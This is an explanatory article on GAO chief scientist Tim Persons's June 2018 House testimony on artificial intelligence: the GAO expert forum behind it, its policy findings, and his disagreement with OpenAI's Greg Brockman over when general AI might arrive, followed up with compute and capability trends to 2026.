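# Tim Persons's 2018 testimony to the US House on artificial intelligence policy

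## What were the hearing and the GAO report behind it?

On 26 June 2018 Tim Persons, chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), testified about artificial intelligence (AI) to two subcommittees of the House of Representatives. GAO audits, evaluates and investigates for Congress. Persons presented a study of AI that GAO had published three months earlier. Most of it reports what 21 experts told GAO at a two-day meeting in July 2017. Greg Brockman of the AI company OpenAI and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also testified at the hearing.

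Persons joined GAO in July 2008, according to GAO's *Timothy M. Persons*, and stayed until 2022. Before that, he was the first chief technology officer of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He has degrees in physics, nuclear physics and computer science and a doctorate in biomedical engineering. He testified to Congress twelve times while at GAO, according to a later biography, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Timothy Persons*. GAO's chief scientist helps its other teams with subjects such as nuclear engineering and leads its technology assessments (GAO, 2014).

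A technology assessment is a GAO report that explains a technology to Congress and sets out what it may mean for policy. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) formally defines it as a balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including its indirect and delayed effects. Congress used to have a separate agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies before Congress ended its funding in 1995. GAO took up the work as a pilot in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts 16 assessments that GAO completed from then until 2019.

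GAO's audits often end in recommendations, which GAO then tracks, but its technology assessments don't make any. In late 2019, after the AI study came out, GAO began to include "policy options" in some assessments, which are possible actions with an analysis of each. The AI study gives Congress a list of matters that experts thought deserved attention.

### How GAO made the 2018 assessment

GAO produced *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the study that Persons presented, from January 2017 to March 2018. GAO's own staff chose AI as a topic, and Gene Dodaro, the Comptroller General and head of GAO, decided to hold an expert forum. GAO then briefed Republican and Democratic staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, who wrote a letter requesting the work. The same committee heard Persons's testimony in June 2018.

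GAO chose four sectors in which mistakes by an AI system could do serious harm: cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. For each, its analysts read the literature, interviewed specialists and wrote a profile of how people were using AI. GAO sent the participants the four profiles beforehand as background reading, so that people from very different fields would have something in common to discuss. It did not intend the profiles to be definitive.

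The National Academies, the private non-profit bodies that advise the US government on science, helped to choose the participants. They drew up a list of names before seeing GAO's suggestions, so that GAO's preferences would not steer the search. GAO made the final choice. Its test for an expert was fairly loose. People qualified if they held a significant position in a relevant organisation, or had a record of publishing on AI or speaking about it on expert panels. Each participant filled in a form on conflicts of interest, and five reported investments or positions that their advice might affect. GAO judged these conflicts immaterial because the group as a whole was balanced and the study would make no recommendations.

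The group met in Washington on 6 and 7 July 2017. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, spoke on cybersecurity, and Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, on automated vehicles. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, spoke on criminal justice. Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research discussed fairness in decisions made by machine learning, and Jo Ann Barefoot, who runs a consultancy, covered finance. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's director of strategy and communications, spoke twice, once on AI "in the greater interest of humanity". Most talks lasted seven minutes, and open discussion followed each group of talks.

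(GAO's figure of 21 does not match its own list of participants, which has 23 names, three of them GAO officials. The agenda suggests why. Persons and his colleague James-Christian Blockwood opened the meeting and introduced the material, and without those two the number of speakers is exactly 21. That total includes GAO's chief economist, Oliver Richard, so one of the 21 experts worked for GAO.)

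GAO recorded the forum and had it transcribed. Its staff used the transcript to write an outline of the discussion, sent the outline to the participants for correction, and later circulated a draft of the whole report. Two experts who had not attended also reviewed the draft, one for the technical content and one for the economics. Several federal agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Transportation and Justice, supplied technical comments. GAO also consulted several dozen other people, among them the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and the economists Susan Athey and Erik Brynjolfsson.

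### How to read "participants said"

GAO attributed almost every claim in the assessment to speakers without naming them, because it had promised participants that it would not link anyone to a particular comment without permission. "Forum participants" means that more than one person contributed to a point, though the report doesn't give the number. The report attributes many of the policy proposals to only "one participant". GAO added that the views in the report are not necessarily those of all the participants, their employers or GAO.

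The hearing did not always make clear which forum participants had supported a proposal. One proposal was for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which firms can test new products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. *Artificial Intelligence* (Persons, 2018), the written statement for the hearing, attributed the case for sandboxes to "one participant". The summary at the front of the assessment lists them among the research areas that "participants" had highlighted. When Persons spoke to the subcommittees, he said that "new regulatory approaches are needed", including sandboxes, and cited a separate GAO report on financial technology in support, but he did not attribute the idea to anyone. Others at the forum may well have agreed about sandboxes, but a member of Congress could not have known that from his spoken testimony.

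A forum like this can show that people who knew the subject were worried about something in mid-2017, and why. It can also bring out disagreements that a single author might miss, and GAO left some of these unresolved. For example, one participant hoped that AI would reduce human bias in policymaking, and another answered that biased data would produce biased results.

The GAO report cannot show that a proposal would work, or how widely the experts held a view, since GAO described no vote or survey of the group. Under GAO's own handbook, which uses this forum as an example of how to gather testimony from experts, analysts should weigh the objectivity, credibility and reliability of such evidence. GAO's staff could do that because they knew who had said what, but outside readers don't. If a participant argues that manufacturers and users should share the costs of security breaches, for example,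 readers would need to know whether that person sells security software. Readers can more easily check published estimates that participants relayed, such as one by the consultancy McKinsey of how many tasks machines could take over, because GAO gives the references.

GAO designed the forum to help ensure "that all significant viewpoints were represented", but it had only 21 participants, mostly professors, company executives and officials. The effect of AI on jobs was one of the main subjects, yet GAO listed nobody from a trade union among the participants or the other experts it consulted. Civil-liberties groups were also missing from the forum, although GAO consulted a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns on digital rights.

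GAO was open about most of this. It stated that it was not using the experts' testimony to develop recommendations, and the method is reasonable within that limit. It produces a decent overview of the issues as informed people saw them almost a year before Persons testified.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the three waves

Much of the hearing depended on the distinction between narrow and general AI, which GAO took from AI researchers. Narrow AI performs a specific task or works in one domain. GAO's examples include tax-preparation software and the chatbots of the time, which answered questions about a particular product. General AI, or AGI, has intelligence comparable to or greater than a human's across the range of contexts in which humans interact. GAO had only fictional examples of general AI, the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the android Data from *Star Trek*.

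GAO's definition of general AI does not specify which contexts count or how a system's performance in them should compare with a person's, so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given machine qualified. GAO also reported that general AI was thought unlikely for decades, a forecast it attributed to "some observers" rather than "forum participants". No session on the forum's agenda dealt with when general AI might arrive. Brockman disputed the forecast at the hearing.

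GAO also described the field using a scheme from John Launchbury, who had run the Information Innovation Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He sorted AI into three waves by how well systems perceive, learn, abstract and reason.

The first wave is handcrafted knowledge. Experts write down the rules of their field, and a computer applies them. GAO's example is tax software. Accountants and lawyers turn the tax code into rules, the user enters the figures, and the program works out the return. Such a program reasons well within its rules, but it cannot learn or make sense of the world outside them.

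The second wave is statistical learning, in which an algorithm infers its own rules from data. GAO's examples include voice-activated assistants. In Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Launchbury explained how engineers train a neural network, the main technique of this kind. They start with random calculations, run an example through them, compare the result with the right answer and adjust the calculations slightly, then repeat this 50,000 or 100,000 times. The finished system is good at telling one face or vowel from another, but it reasons poorly and can fail in strange ways. Launchbury showed a picture of a panda that an engineer had altered too subtly for a person to notice, after which the vision system classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

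Launchbury called the third wave contextual adaptation. These systems would build models of what they perceive and use them to reason, learn from one or two examples and explain their results. Launchbury wanted a system that could explain why it had labeled a picture "cat" by pointing to the ears, paws and fur, whereas a statistical classifier could show only that "cat" had the highest probability. GAO uses the term "explainable AI" for systems that can give users such reasons.

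GAO's example of the third wave is a ship that can sail for months without human intervention while sensing other vessels and keeping to the sea lanes. Launchbury had placed what is evidently the same ship in the second wave. His classification seems better, because GAO itself put self-driving cars in the second wave and does not describe the ship as explaining its decisions. Persons repeated the example in his written statement, and so presented Congress with a working vessel as an example of technology that, by Launchbury's account, researchers had only begun to build.

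Launchbury began to use the scheme in 2015, according to Galois' *John Launchbury*, partly to put his DARPA office's research portfolio into context. In September 2018 DARPA (2018) announced more than $2 billion for new and existing programmes, and justified the spending as necessary to move to the third wave. GAO presented the scheme to Congress as a neutral account of where AI was heading, although DARPA, one of the field's large funders, used it to explain its own plans.

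### The hearing

The two subcommittees met jointly. Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who chaired the Subcommittee on Research and Technology, presided. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, chaired the Subcommittee on Energy, which had an interest because the Department of Energy runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. One of them, Summit, was ranked first in the world the day before the hearing.

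The charter for the hearing is in its printed record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In the charter, the committee's majority staff wrote that the hearing was meant to help members understand the state of AI and the difference between narrow and general intelligence, and to examine current research to advance general AI and its "game-changing potential". The study Persons presented did not fit this purpose closely, because it deals almost entirely with narrow AI in four sectors.

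Brockman was better placed to speak on that subject because he was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, which Comstock introduced as a nonprofit research company. He had previously held the same technology post at the payments firm Stripe. Li appeared as co-founder and chair of AI4ALL, a nonprofit that tries to bring a wider range of people into the field. She also directed Stanford's AI laboratory and was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud.

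The committee had invited a fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell, who directed the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, but a medical emergency kept him away. Comstock put his written testimony into the record, which also includes his answers to questions that members sent after the hearing.

Persons spoke first and had five minutes. He covered the difference between narrow and general AI, the effect of AI on jobs and training, and what the federal government might do.

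## What did Persons tell Congress to consider?

Persons's written statement for GAO gave the subcommittees eight subjects to consider, all from the forum. Four were policy areas: sharing data, improving safety and security, updating the approach to regulation, and deciding which risks and ethical trade-offs are acceptable. The other four were research areas: regulatory sandboxes, labelled data, the effects of AI on jobs and training, and computational ethics (GAO's term for the moral behaviour of AI software) together with explainable AI. Persons could mention these only briefly in his five minutes of speaking. Most of the reasoning and nearly all the good examples are in the assessment, and a few important points are missing from the testimony altogether.

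### Data

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, but the people who hold those examples often don't want to share them. Forum participants told GAO that companies worry about hackers and about exposing their technology. Federal agencies also restrict data that researchers could use, sometimes requiring several security clearances and nondisclosure agreements. In criminal justice, jurisdictions organise their records differently, so even willing agencies would struggle to pool them.

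Participants proposed a "safe space", modeled on aviation, in which companies would share data while protecting their intellectual property, brands and customers' privacy. One participant reported that researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does federally funded research, had credited this kind of sharing in aviation with reducing the number of accidents. Another said that a safe space for automated vehicles should start with a few manufacturers, who would define what data they needed and the scenarios in which they would use the data.

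The aviation case is weak evidence because it reached Congress third-hand and without accident figures. Carmakers may also have more to lose than airlines from sharing data. Airlines mostly fly aircraft that other companies designed, whereas a carmaker's driving data could be a large part of what makes its self-driving system worth buying.

Even when the data is available, someone may have to label each example with the right answer. GAO gave an example from cybersecurity. One program searches records of users' online behaviour for anything unusual and ranks what it finds. A human analyst labels each event as normal or as a particular kind of attack. A second program learns from the labels to predict attacks, and the cycle repeats. In one test this combination detected 85 per cent of attacks, roughly three times as many as a program working without labels, and produced a fifth as many false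 alarms. However, an attacker who corrupts the training data could teach the program to overlook an attack.

Persons left this case out of his testimony. He told Congress that better labels make AI more accurate, and that the government could support standards for labelling.

### Who pays for poor security

One participant argued that security breaches cost far more than preventing them, and that the people who build security systems do not pay for the breaches. If so, a manufacturer can save money by skimping on security and leave its customers with the loss. The participant wanted policymakers to consider a framework for sharing costs and liabilities between manufacturers and users.

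A participant suggested a security rating for automated vehicles, modelled on the federal Five-Star Safety Ratings Program, which lets buyers compare how well cars protect them in a crash. Testers could try to hack the vehicles' computers and rate how well they resist. Insurers might also put pressure on carmakers, since they would notice if thieves were stealing one model unusually often.

Unlike the barrier in a crash test, however, hackers adapt, so a five-star security rating could be out of date within weeks. A cybersecurity expert also warned GAO that advertising a product as safer may make it a bigger target. Ratings could still be useful, but testers would need to keep repeating the tests.

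The subcommittees did not get to consider any of this, because GAO's written statement left out the ratings and mentioned only "some kind of framework". Persons had attributed the idea of sharing the costs more evenly to one participant, but the trade publication Federal Times then reported it as his own suggestion.

### Proactive, but not premature

Congress received two pieces of advice on regulation that were in tension. One participant wanted regulators to be proactive and commit resources because the technology was changing so quickly. Another said the federal government should avoid setting standards for automated vehicles prematurely. GAO's written statement links the two with "for example," which presents holding back on standards as an example of being proactive.

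According to GAO's assessment, one participant said that a new vehicle safety standard can take up to seven years. The government could instead issue guidance, let manufacturers use it to design their vehicles, and turn the best practices into standards as they emerged. On this reading, regulators should hire people, collect data and give guidance early, but wait to set requirements for how cars are built.

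That seems sensible, but nobody explained how regulators would know that a practice was good enough to make compulsory, or what would protect other road users in the meantime. Waiting also caused problems for the industry, since states had begun to pass a confusing patchwork of laws.

Regulatory sandboxes were meant to help with this problem in finance, where, according to one participant, regulators are trained to be risk averse. The participant wanted regulators to have a place to try alternative rules on a small scale. Speaking for GAO, Persons described sandboxes as places to test AI products, services and business models. One trial could test both rules and products, but whether a rule works is a separate question from whether a product works.

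In lending, for example, a participant said that lenders stick to FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, because they fear that other methods would get them into trouble under fair-lending rules. People with little credit history then can't borrow. A sandbox might let a lender use other data to choose a few thousand borrowers, who would carry some of the risk. The lender would learn whether they repaid their loans, and the regulator could learn whether a different test for discrimination worked.

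### Laws written with people in mind

A participant said AI could cause trouble for laws that depend on what a person intended, such as those against market manipulation. One form of manipulation is spoofing, in which a trader places orders without meaning to complete them. This gives other traders a false idea of supply or demand, and the spoofer profits from their reaction.

A program told to learn to make money might find that placing and cancelling orders moves the price. Its programmer may never have thought of spoofing, and a court can't easily establish intent by questioning the program. The participant said it was unclear how prosecutors could use current laws against the program's creator. Persons relayed the problem without offering a solution, but Congress could hold firms responsible for what their trading programs do, regardless of intent.

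Risk-assessment tools, which courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, raised constitutional questions. A participant told GAO that a tool that considers race, class or gender might violate a defendant's right to equal protection under the 14th Amendment and right to due process under the 5th and 14th. Some tools also require the defendant to complete a questionnaire or interview, which raised a concern about the 5th Amendment right against self-incrimination because a defendant who refuses might be penalized. The participant said courts and academics had not explored this concern well.

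Persons's written statement covered equal protection and due process but not self-incrimination. That is a pity, because self-incrimination has the simplest remedy of the three, which is to use tools that require no answers from the defendant. Some tools already work this way.

Patents and copyright came up after the hearing. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had worked in particle physics, asked in writing whether the current standard for what qualifies for a patent helps or hinders AI innovation. Answering for GAO, Persons passed on three problems that one participant had raised:

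- An inventor can get a patent or copyright without revealing much of the software's code. That may be a problem where public safety, liability or criminal justice is at stake.
- Patents last 20 years and corporate copyrights 120, which the participant thought too long for such a fast-moving field. (Strictly, a corporate copyright ends 95 years after publication if that comes sooner.) The participant preferred the model of drug regulation, in which a company gets four or five years of exclusivity in return for making its clinical trial data available to potential competitors.
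- If a program's creative results come partly from the actions of many people, it is unclear whether to credit the program alone or its creators.

These are real problems, but they concern disclosure, duration and authorship, and Foster had asked about eligibility. Jaime Carbonell, the witness who had missed the hearing, was asked much the same question. He wrote that the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* had made software methods harder to patent, although more recent interpretations were better balanced. Persons was reporting what the forum had discussed, which limited how fully he could answer a member's question.

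### Current practice as the benchmark

Persons told the subcommittees that the government could support benchmarking AI against the status quo, and added, "It's always risk versus risk." The idea came from a participant who said that AI should be judged against current practice, not perfection.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that human drivers have 10 serious crashes per million trips and automated cars have 8. A regulator who insists on perfection will keep automated cars off the road because they still crash, while one who compares them with human drivers will allow them and prevent two serious crashes per million trips.

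The argument holds if human drivers have 10 crashes per million trips, but that figure is uncertain. The same participant told GAO that we don't have a firm understanding of current practice, and another said the same about how humans drive. Some driving data exist, but they are proprietary and very hard to get. If the true human figure could be anywhere from 6 to 12, cars with 8 crashes per million trips might prevent four crashes or cause two more.

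The comparison also has to be between similar driving conditions. If the automated cars had their 8 crashes on dry, well-marked roads where humans would have had only 5, they are worse than the drivers they replace, even though they do better on the overall averages. One participant suggested working with insurers that already collect driving data. Another replied that the context would matter, since a record of hard braking doesn't show whether a child had run into the road.

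GAO's written statement included the argument for using current practice as a benchmark but omitted the warning that people understand current practice poorly. Without that warning, the benchmark sounds ready to use, but regulators would first have to find out how well people perform.

Criminal justice offers a somewhat better baseline, because courts record whom they release. GAO cited a 2017 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which using an algorithm's predictions could cut jail populations by 42 per cent with no increase in crime. But nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A tool could also make fewer mistakes than judges overall and still produce worse results for some people, if most of its mistakes were about one group.

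### Explanations and ethics

Persons told the subcommittees that federal support for research on explainable AI could help to establish trust. GAO had warned in its background profile on vehicles that the basis for an AI system's decision might be impossible to trace, which would make it hard to assign fault. Researchers working on explainable AI are trying to solve this problem. Investigators cannot determine from a crash rate why a particular car hit a particular cyclist, and one participant used that case to argue that people must be able to inspect the system afterwards.

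Other systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret. Defence lawyers had struggled to get the source code of programs that calculate the strength of a DNA match. These programs did not use AI at the time, but they raised similar issues. A California appeals court overturned a decision to give the defence access, while a federal judge in New York found that the defence had a right to the code. Better research on explainable AI would not have helped those defendants much, because they needed a court order to get the code.

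Computational ethics starts from the fact that designers can't foresee every situation. A driver who sees children playing near the road has to weigh reaching a destination against safety and the law, and an automated car would have to do something similar. One participant proposed that a system could compare the good and bad effects it had expected with the actual ones, and adjust after a mistake.

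That would help a car that misjudged how likely a child was to run out, but it would not settle how much delay to accept to reduce the risk to the child, which is a question about values. A participant pointed out that developers' values may not match those of their users or of society. Some participants were uneasy about relying on the non-binding principles that technologists had written for themselves, and several wanted economists, legal scholars and philosophers to help decide such questions.

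### Jobs and training

Persons told the subcommittees that call-centre and retail jobs may be particularly vulnerable in the near term, and that demand for skills that complement AI should grow in the long term. When Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked about the overall effect, Persons replied that "nobody really knows". He added that new technology had often led to a net increase in jobs.

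Persons gave Randy Weber a weaker example. He said electronic tolling may have cost some toll collectors their jobs but "freed them up" to perhaps do other things. He gave no evidence of what they went on to do.

The assessment includes figures that Persons did not give Congress, from a participant who cited a McKinsey estimate. In the most extreme case, McKinsey estimated, machines could fully automate 51 per cent of the tasks it examined, but less than 5 per cent of jobs, by 2035. These figures can both be true because a job consists of many tasks, and a machine fully automates the job only if it can do all of them.

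In a hypothetical set of 100 jobs with ten equal tasks each, machines can do all ten tasks in four jobs, five tasks in 86 jobs and four tasks in the remaining ten. Machines can therefore do 510 of the 1,000 tasks, or 51 per cent, but they can do every task in only 4 per cent of the jobs.

The smaller figure is not a forecast of job losses. An employer who could freely rearrange the 490 tasks remaining in this example would need only 49 people, but might keep many more if lower costs brought in more customers. The participant also noted that workers whose jobs are partly automated may keep them but earn less.

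Fei-Fei Li distinguished tasks from jobs at the hearing. She said it was hard to imagine AI replacing nurses, but that it could take over some of their work typing up charts.

A case from finance shows why AI's effect on jobs is hard to measure. GAO described a firm that used to open new call centres as it gained customers. The firm began using AI to answer the inquiries the system could resolve with confidence, passed the rest to staff, and found that it could grow faster. A count of layoffs would not include any workers the firm would otherwise have hired.

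Persons also wanted changes to education. He said workers would need a deeper understanding of probability and statistics across most academic disciplines, along with competence in ethics and risk management. One forum participant thought shorter, periodic training might work better than the traditional four-year degree.

Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked what would reduce the uncertainty about jobs. Persons suggested that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which already collects data on the labour market, might update what it collects and ask "more or better questions". He did not specify the questions, but the call-centre case suggests asking which tasks employers have handed to software and how many people they would have hired without it.

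## Why did Persons and OpenAI disagree about general AI, and who was closer?

Persons told the subcommittees that full general AI was unlikely "for decades, if at all". OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it might come sooner than most people expected and that nobody could confidently rule this out. Brockman was closer, mainly because he claimed less. But he badly overestimated how fast computing power would grow, and people still disagree about whether general AI has arrived.

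### The exchange

The words "if at all" were new. In its written statement, GAO had repeated the forecast of "decades" from "some observers" but had not suggested that general AI might never come. GAO gave the forecast twice in the 2018 assessment without naming an observer or citing a source. When Persons spoke, he left out the observers, so the forecast sounded like GAO's own finding. He also listed the distinction between narrow and general AI first among three "key insights" from GAO's work.

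Barbara Comstock needed no persuading. She had already said in her opening remarks that "we are decades away" from such systems.

Daniel Lipinski noticed that Brockman disagreed with GAO and asked whether GAO was missing something. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's record of the hearing, Brockman replied that he didn't know the report well enough to comment on it directly, although his colleague Jack Clark had spoken at GAO's forum. Instead, he based his argument on the growth of computing power.

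Persons answered that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how soon general AI would come. He said that real problems are extremely complex and that human intelligence is hard to imitate when nobody has really defined or understood it. He added that GAO's experts had talked about AI making people better at what they do rather than replacing them. Lipinski, who was short of time, then cut him off to ask about jobs.

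Complexity was a good reason for doubt in 2018. In her written testimony, Fei-Fei Li described an algorithm from her laboratory that captioned a photo as a man riding a horse but did not recognize that both were statues. The lack of a definition is a weaker reason. It makes it hard to tell when someone has built general AI, but engineers can build things they have no theory of. Brockman's written testimony gave the example of translation software that learned from large collections of text, without any of the rules human translators use. The view that AI will help people rather than replace them is about how people will use AI, and is little evidence of what AI will be able to do.

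Persons accepted that computing power was growing exponentially. He never explained why general AI would take decades anyway.

After the hearing, Comstock asked Persons in writing what the most effective research path to general AI was and who should follow it. He answered that GAO's assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI" and that government, industry and academics should all do research. This described the assessment accurately but is hard to reconcile with his opening testimony. In that testimony, Persons had passed on a common opinion, which was reasonable, but he had given it more authority than GAO's work could support.

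### Brockman's case

OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's examples included starting companies, making business deals and writing books. GAO's definition covers all the contexts in which humans interact, so a machine that was very bad at raising a child, for instance, could meet OpenAI's definition but not GAO's.

Brockman said AI systems are built on data, computing power and algorithms. Data was becoming less of an obstacle because new systems relied less on examples that people had labelled. One of OpenAI's recent networks, the first of its GPT models, had learned from the text of 7,000 books. Another system, OpenAI Five, learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

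OpenAI's main evidence was the growth in computing power. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer hardware, it would have grown only 12-fold.

The arithmetic is right. A 300,000-fold rise takes slightly more than 18 doublings, or about 64 months at 3.5 months each. Moore's law, which Brockman took as a doubling every 18 months, would give about a 12-fold rise in that time. Brockman was imprecise only in saying that the rise took place over six years, since doubling every 3.5 months for six full years would give a rise of more than 1.5 million-fold.

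He told the members to imagine a phone battery whose life grew from one day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years five years later. The arithmetic also works, since 300,000 days is about 820 years and five more years of the same growth would multiply that by about 145,000.

Brockman's figures came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), released six weeks earlier. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the original version, which has the same numbers. OpenAI later changed the doubling time to 3.4 months and took Moore's law as a doubling every two years, which slightly widened the gap between the two rates.

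OpenAI existed to build AGI, so Brockman had an interest in Congress taking it seriously, but the company did explain how it made its estimates. Its detailed analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, counted the operations in each training run where possible and otherwise estimated them from the number of chips and the days of training. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. An error of a factor of three in the total rise would change the doubling time by only about a third of a month.

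The main gap in the argument, as Brockman admitted, was that nobody knew how much computing power general AI would need, or whether any amount would be enough without new ideas. But the trend still mattered. If general AI needed a million times more computing power than the largest training runs of 2018, reaching that level would take 30 years under Moore's law and less than six on Brockman's trend. Someone who assumed that computers would keep improving at their usual rate could therefore reasonably predict "decades" and be wrong by a factor of five.

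Brockman did not predict that AGI would come soon. He wrote that it seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction", and told Lipinski that for the next five years "we're in a fog".

Taken literally, the two witnesses' statements could both have been right. Someone who sees a 15 per cent chance of general AI within ten years can call it unlikely and also refuse to rule it out. But the statements implied different advice. A member who heard "for decades, if at all" could reasonably leave the subject to a later Congress, while a 15 per cent chance of something that Brockman compared to the agricultural revolution would call for some preparation now.

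### The other two witnesses

Jaime Carbonell's view was closer to Persons's. He called true general intelligence a "still distant goal" and thought the best path was to solve its components first. One component was applying what a system has learned to a related task. A person who can drive a car can usually manage a small truck after a few awkward moments, but software from a self-driving car would misjudge distances because the camera is higher, and the truck would not brake or turn the way the software was designed to handle.

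Carbonell also predicted that as AI became more general, people would keep moving the goalposts to harder tests.

Li did not think it was useful to focus on general AI. She told Comstock that researchers had little consensus on whether the distinction between AI and AGI was necessary, "or even whether it makes sense". She was more concerned about AI that was already affecting finance, criminal justice and healthcare.

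### What happened to computing power

Brockman said he expected the growth to continue for another five years. It did, but more slowly. *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth in computing power for training leading language models at a factor of five per year since 2020. The table compares that rate with the two Brockman gave Congress.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in five years | Time to grow a million-fold |
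|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, as Brockman gave it | 18 months | 10 times | 30 years |
| Brockman's trend from 2012 | 3.5 months | 145,000 times | 6 years |
| Leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 3,000 times | 9 years |

These series measure slightly different things, because OpenAI counted selected results of all kinds and Epoch AI counts language models. Comparing individual training runs supports the same conclusion, though. OpenAI's trend began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. A 300,000-fold rise brings the total to about 1.4 × 10²³. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, some 3,500 times more. Brockman had expected growth of 145,000 times by about 2023, so Grok 4 was only about a fortieth of the size his trend implied for two years earlier.

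Money is probably the main reason. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs of the time had cost less than $10 million. If it cost $5 million, 145,000 times as much computing power would cost about $725 billion, or more than $70 billion if chips provided ten times as much computing power per dollar. OpenAI had warned in its analysis that cost would eventually limit the trend, but Brockman left that warning out of his testimony.

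More computing power also did not always produce a better model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people in 2025. Each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the last, but GPT-5 did not follow this pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

Yet progress sped up. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason through a problem before answering, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Brockman had allowed for something like this when he asked whether more computing power "combined with near-term improvements in algorithmic understanding" might be enough. He was too optimistic about computing power, but better algorithms made up some of the difference.

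### Has general AI arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Brockman, by then the company's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

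When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that AGI was now more of a concept tied to the company's mission, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. This is a retreat from the definition he gave Congress in 2018, which someone could at least try to check.

GPT-6 Astra can work for days on tasks that span several occupations, and it has produced mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. The AGI Society also reported its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Handling unfamiliar environments in this way is close to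 the ability Carbonell found missing in 2018, when a system had to be retrained for each new task.

Reliability is a problem. Huxiu reported that Astra could work alone on tasks for 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. In San Francisco, a shop run by an AI lost $62,000 in four months after it fell behind on the rent and carelessly approved staff leave.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, an educator's review written the day after the launch, concluded that the public evidence did not yet show superiority at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's 2018 definition requires. That seems right for September 2026. Proving hard theorems is valuable, but most paid work doesn't involve it, and employers need that work done properly more than half the time.

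GAO's looser definition is even harder to apply. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's talk of an AGI era. Even within OpenAI, three executives each gave a different answer about how close the company was to AGI. Hanna and Bender had already argued in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term has no precise meaning and that companies define it to suit themselves.

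Part of the 2018 disagreement can now be judged without settling on a definition of general AI. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and find its way around an unfamiliar environment, which is far beyond the product chatbots that GAO used as examples of narrow AI. That progress took eight years, and it makes "if at all" look like the worst part of Persons's forecast. His "decades" could still prove right on a strict reading, since he said "fully achieved" and nobody has shown a machine matching people in everything they do. But the forecast failed if one accepts Brockman's present view of AGI.

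### Measuring progress

Brockman mainly asked Congress to have the government track what AI could do, how fast it was improving and which abilities were likely to come next, so that policy could rest on forecasts rather than intuition. Jerry McNerney asked whether this would need a new agency. Brockman said no, and named three existing bodies: GAO, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and DIUx, a Pentagon unit that works with technology companies. DIUx had already released a set of satellite images and held a public competition using them. Brockman suggested more competitions, and standard environments in which universities and companies could test robots.

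He also argued that if several governments set up measurement teams, those teams would want to compare methods, which would give countries a practical place to start cooperating on AI.

The US government has since taken up part of this. In 2023 the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tests advanced models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost and security. Tests like these show what particular models can do at a particular time. The study Brockman brought to Congress was about the rate of progress, and its closest equivalent is the public record of computing power and capabilities kept by Epoch AI, which is not a government body.

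Measurement is also harder than Brockman made it sound. Astra has scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so an official reporting its result to Congress would have to choose one figure or explain the difference.

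## What did Congress do with the findings?

Congress made little traceable use of GAO's AI study. One member summarised it at the hearing, and two others cited it in a footnote three months later. GAO also finished two projects that Persons had announced, on jobs and on health care, and the Department of Labor acted on the jobs project. Members of Congress later proposed several things the forum's experts had also wanted. But many other people were giving Congress the same ideas in 2018, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that GAO influenced them.

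### The hearing and the written questions

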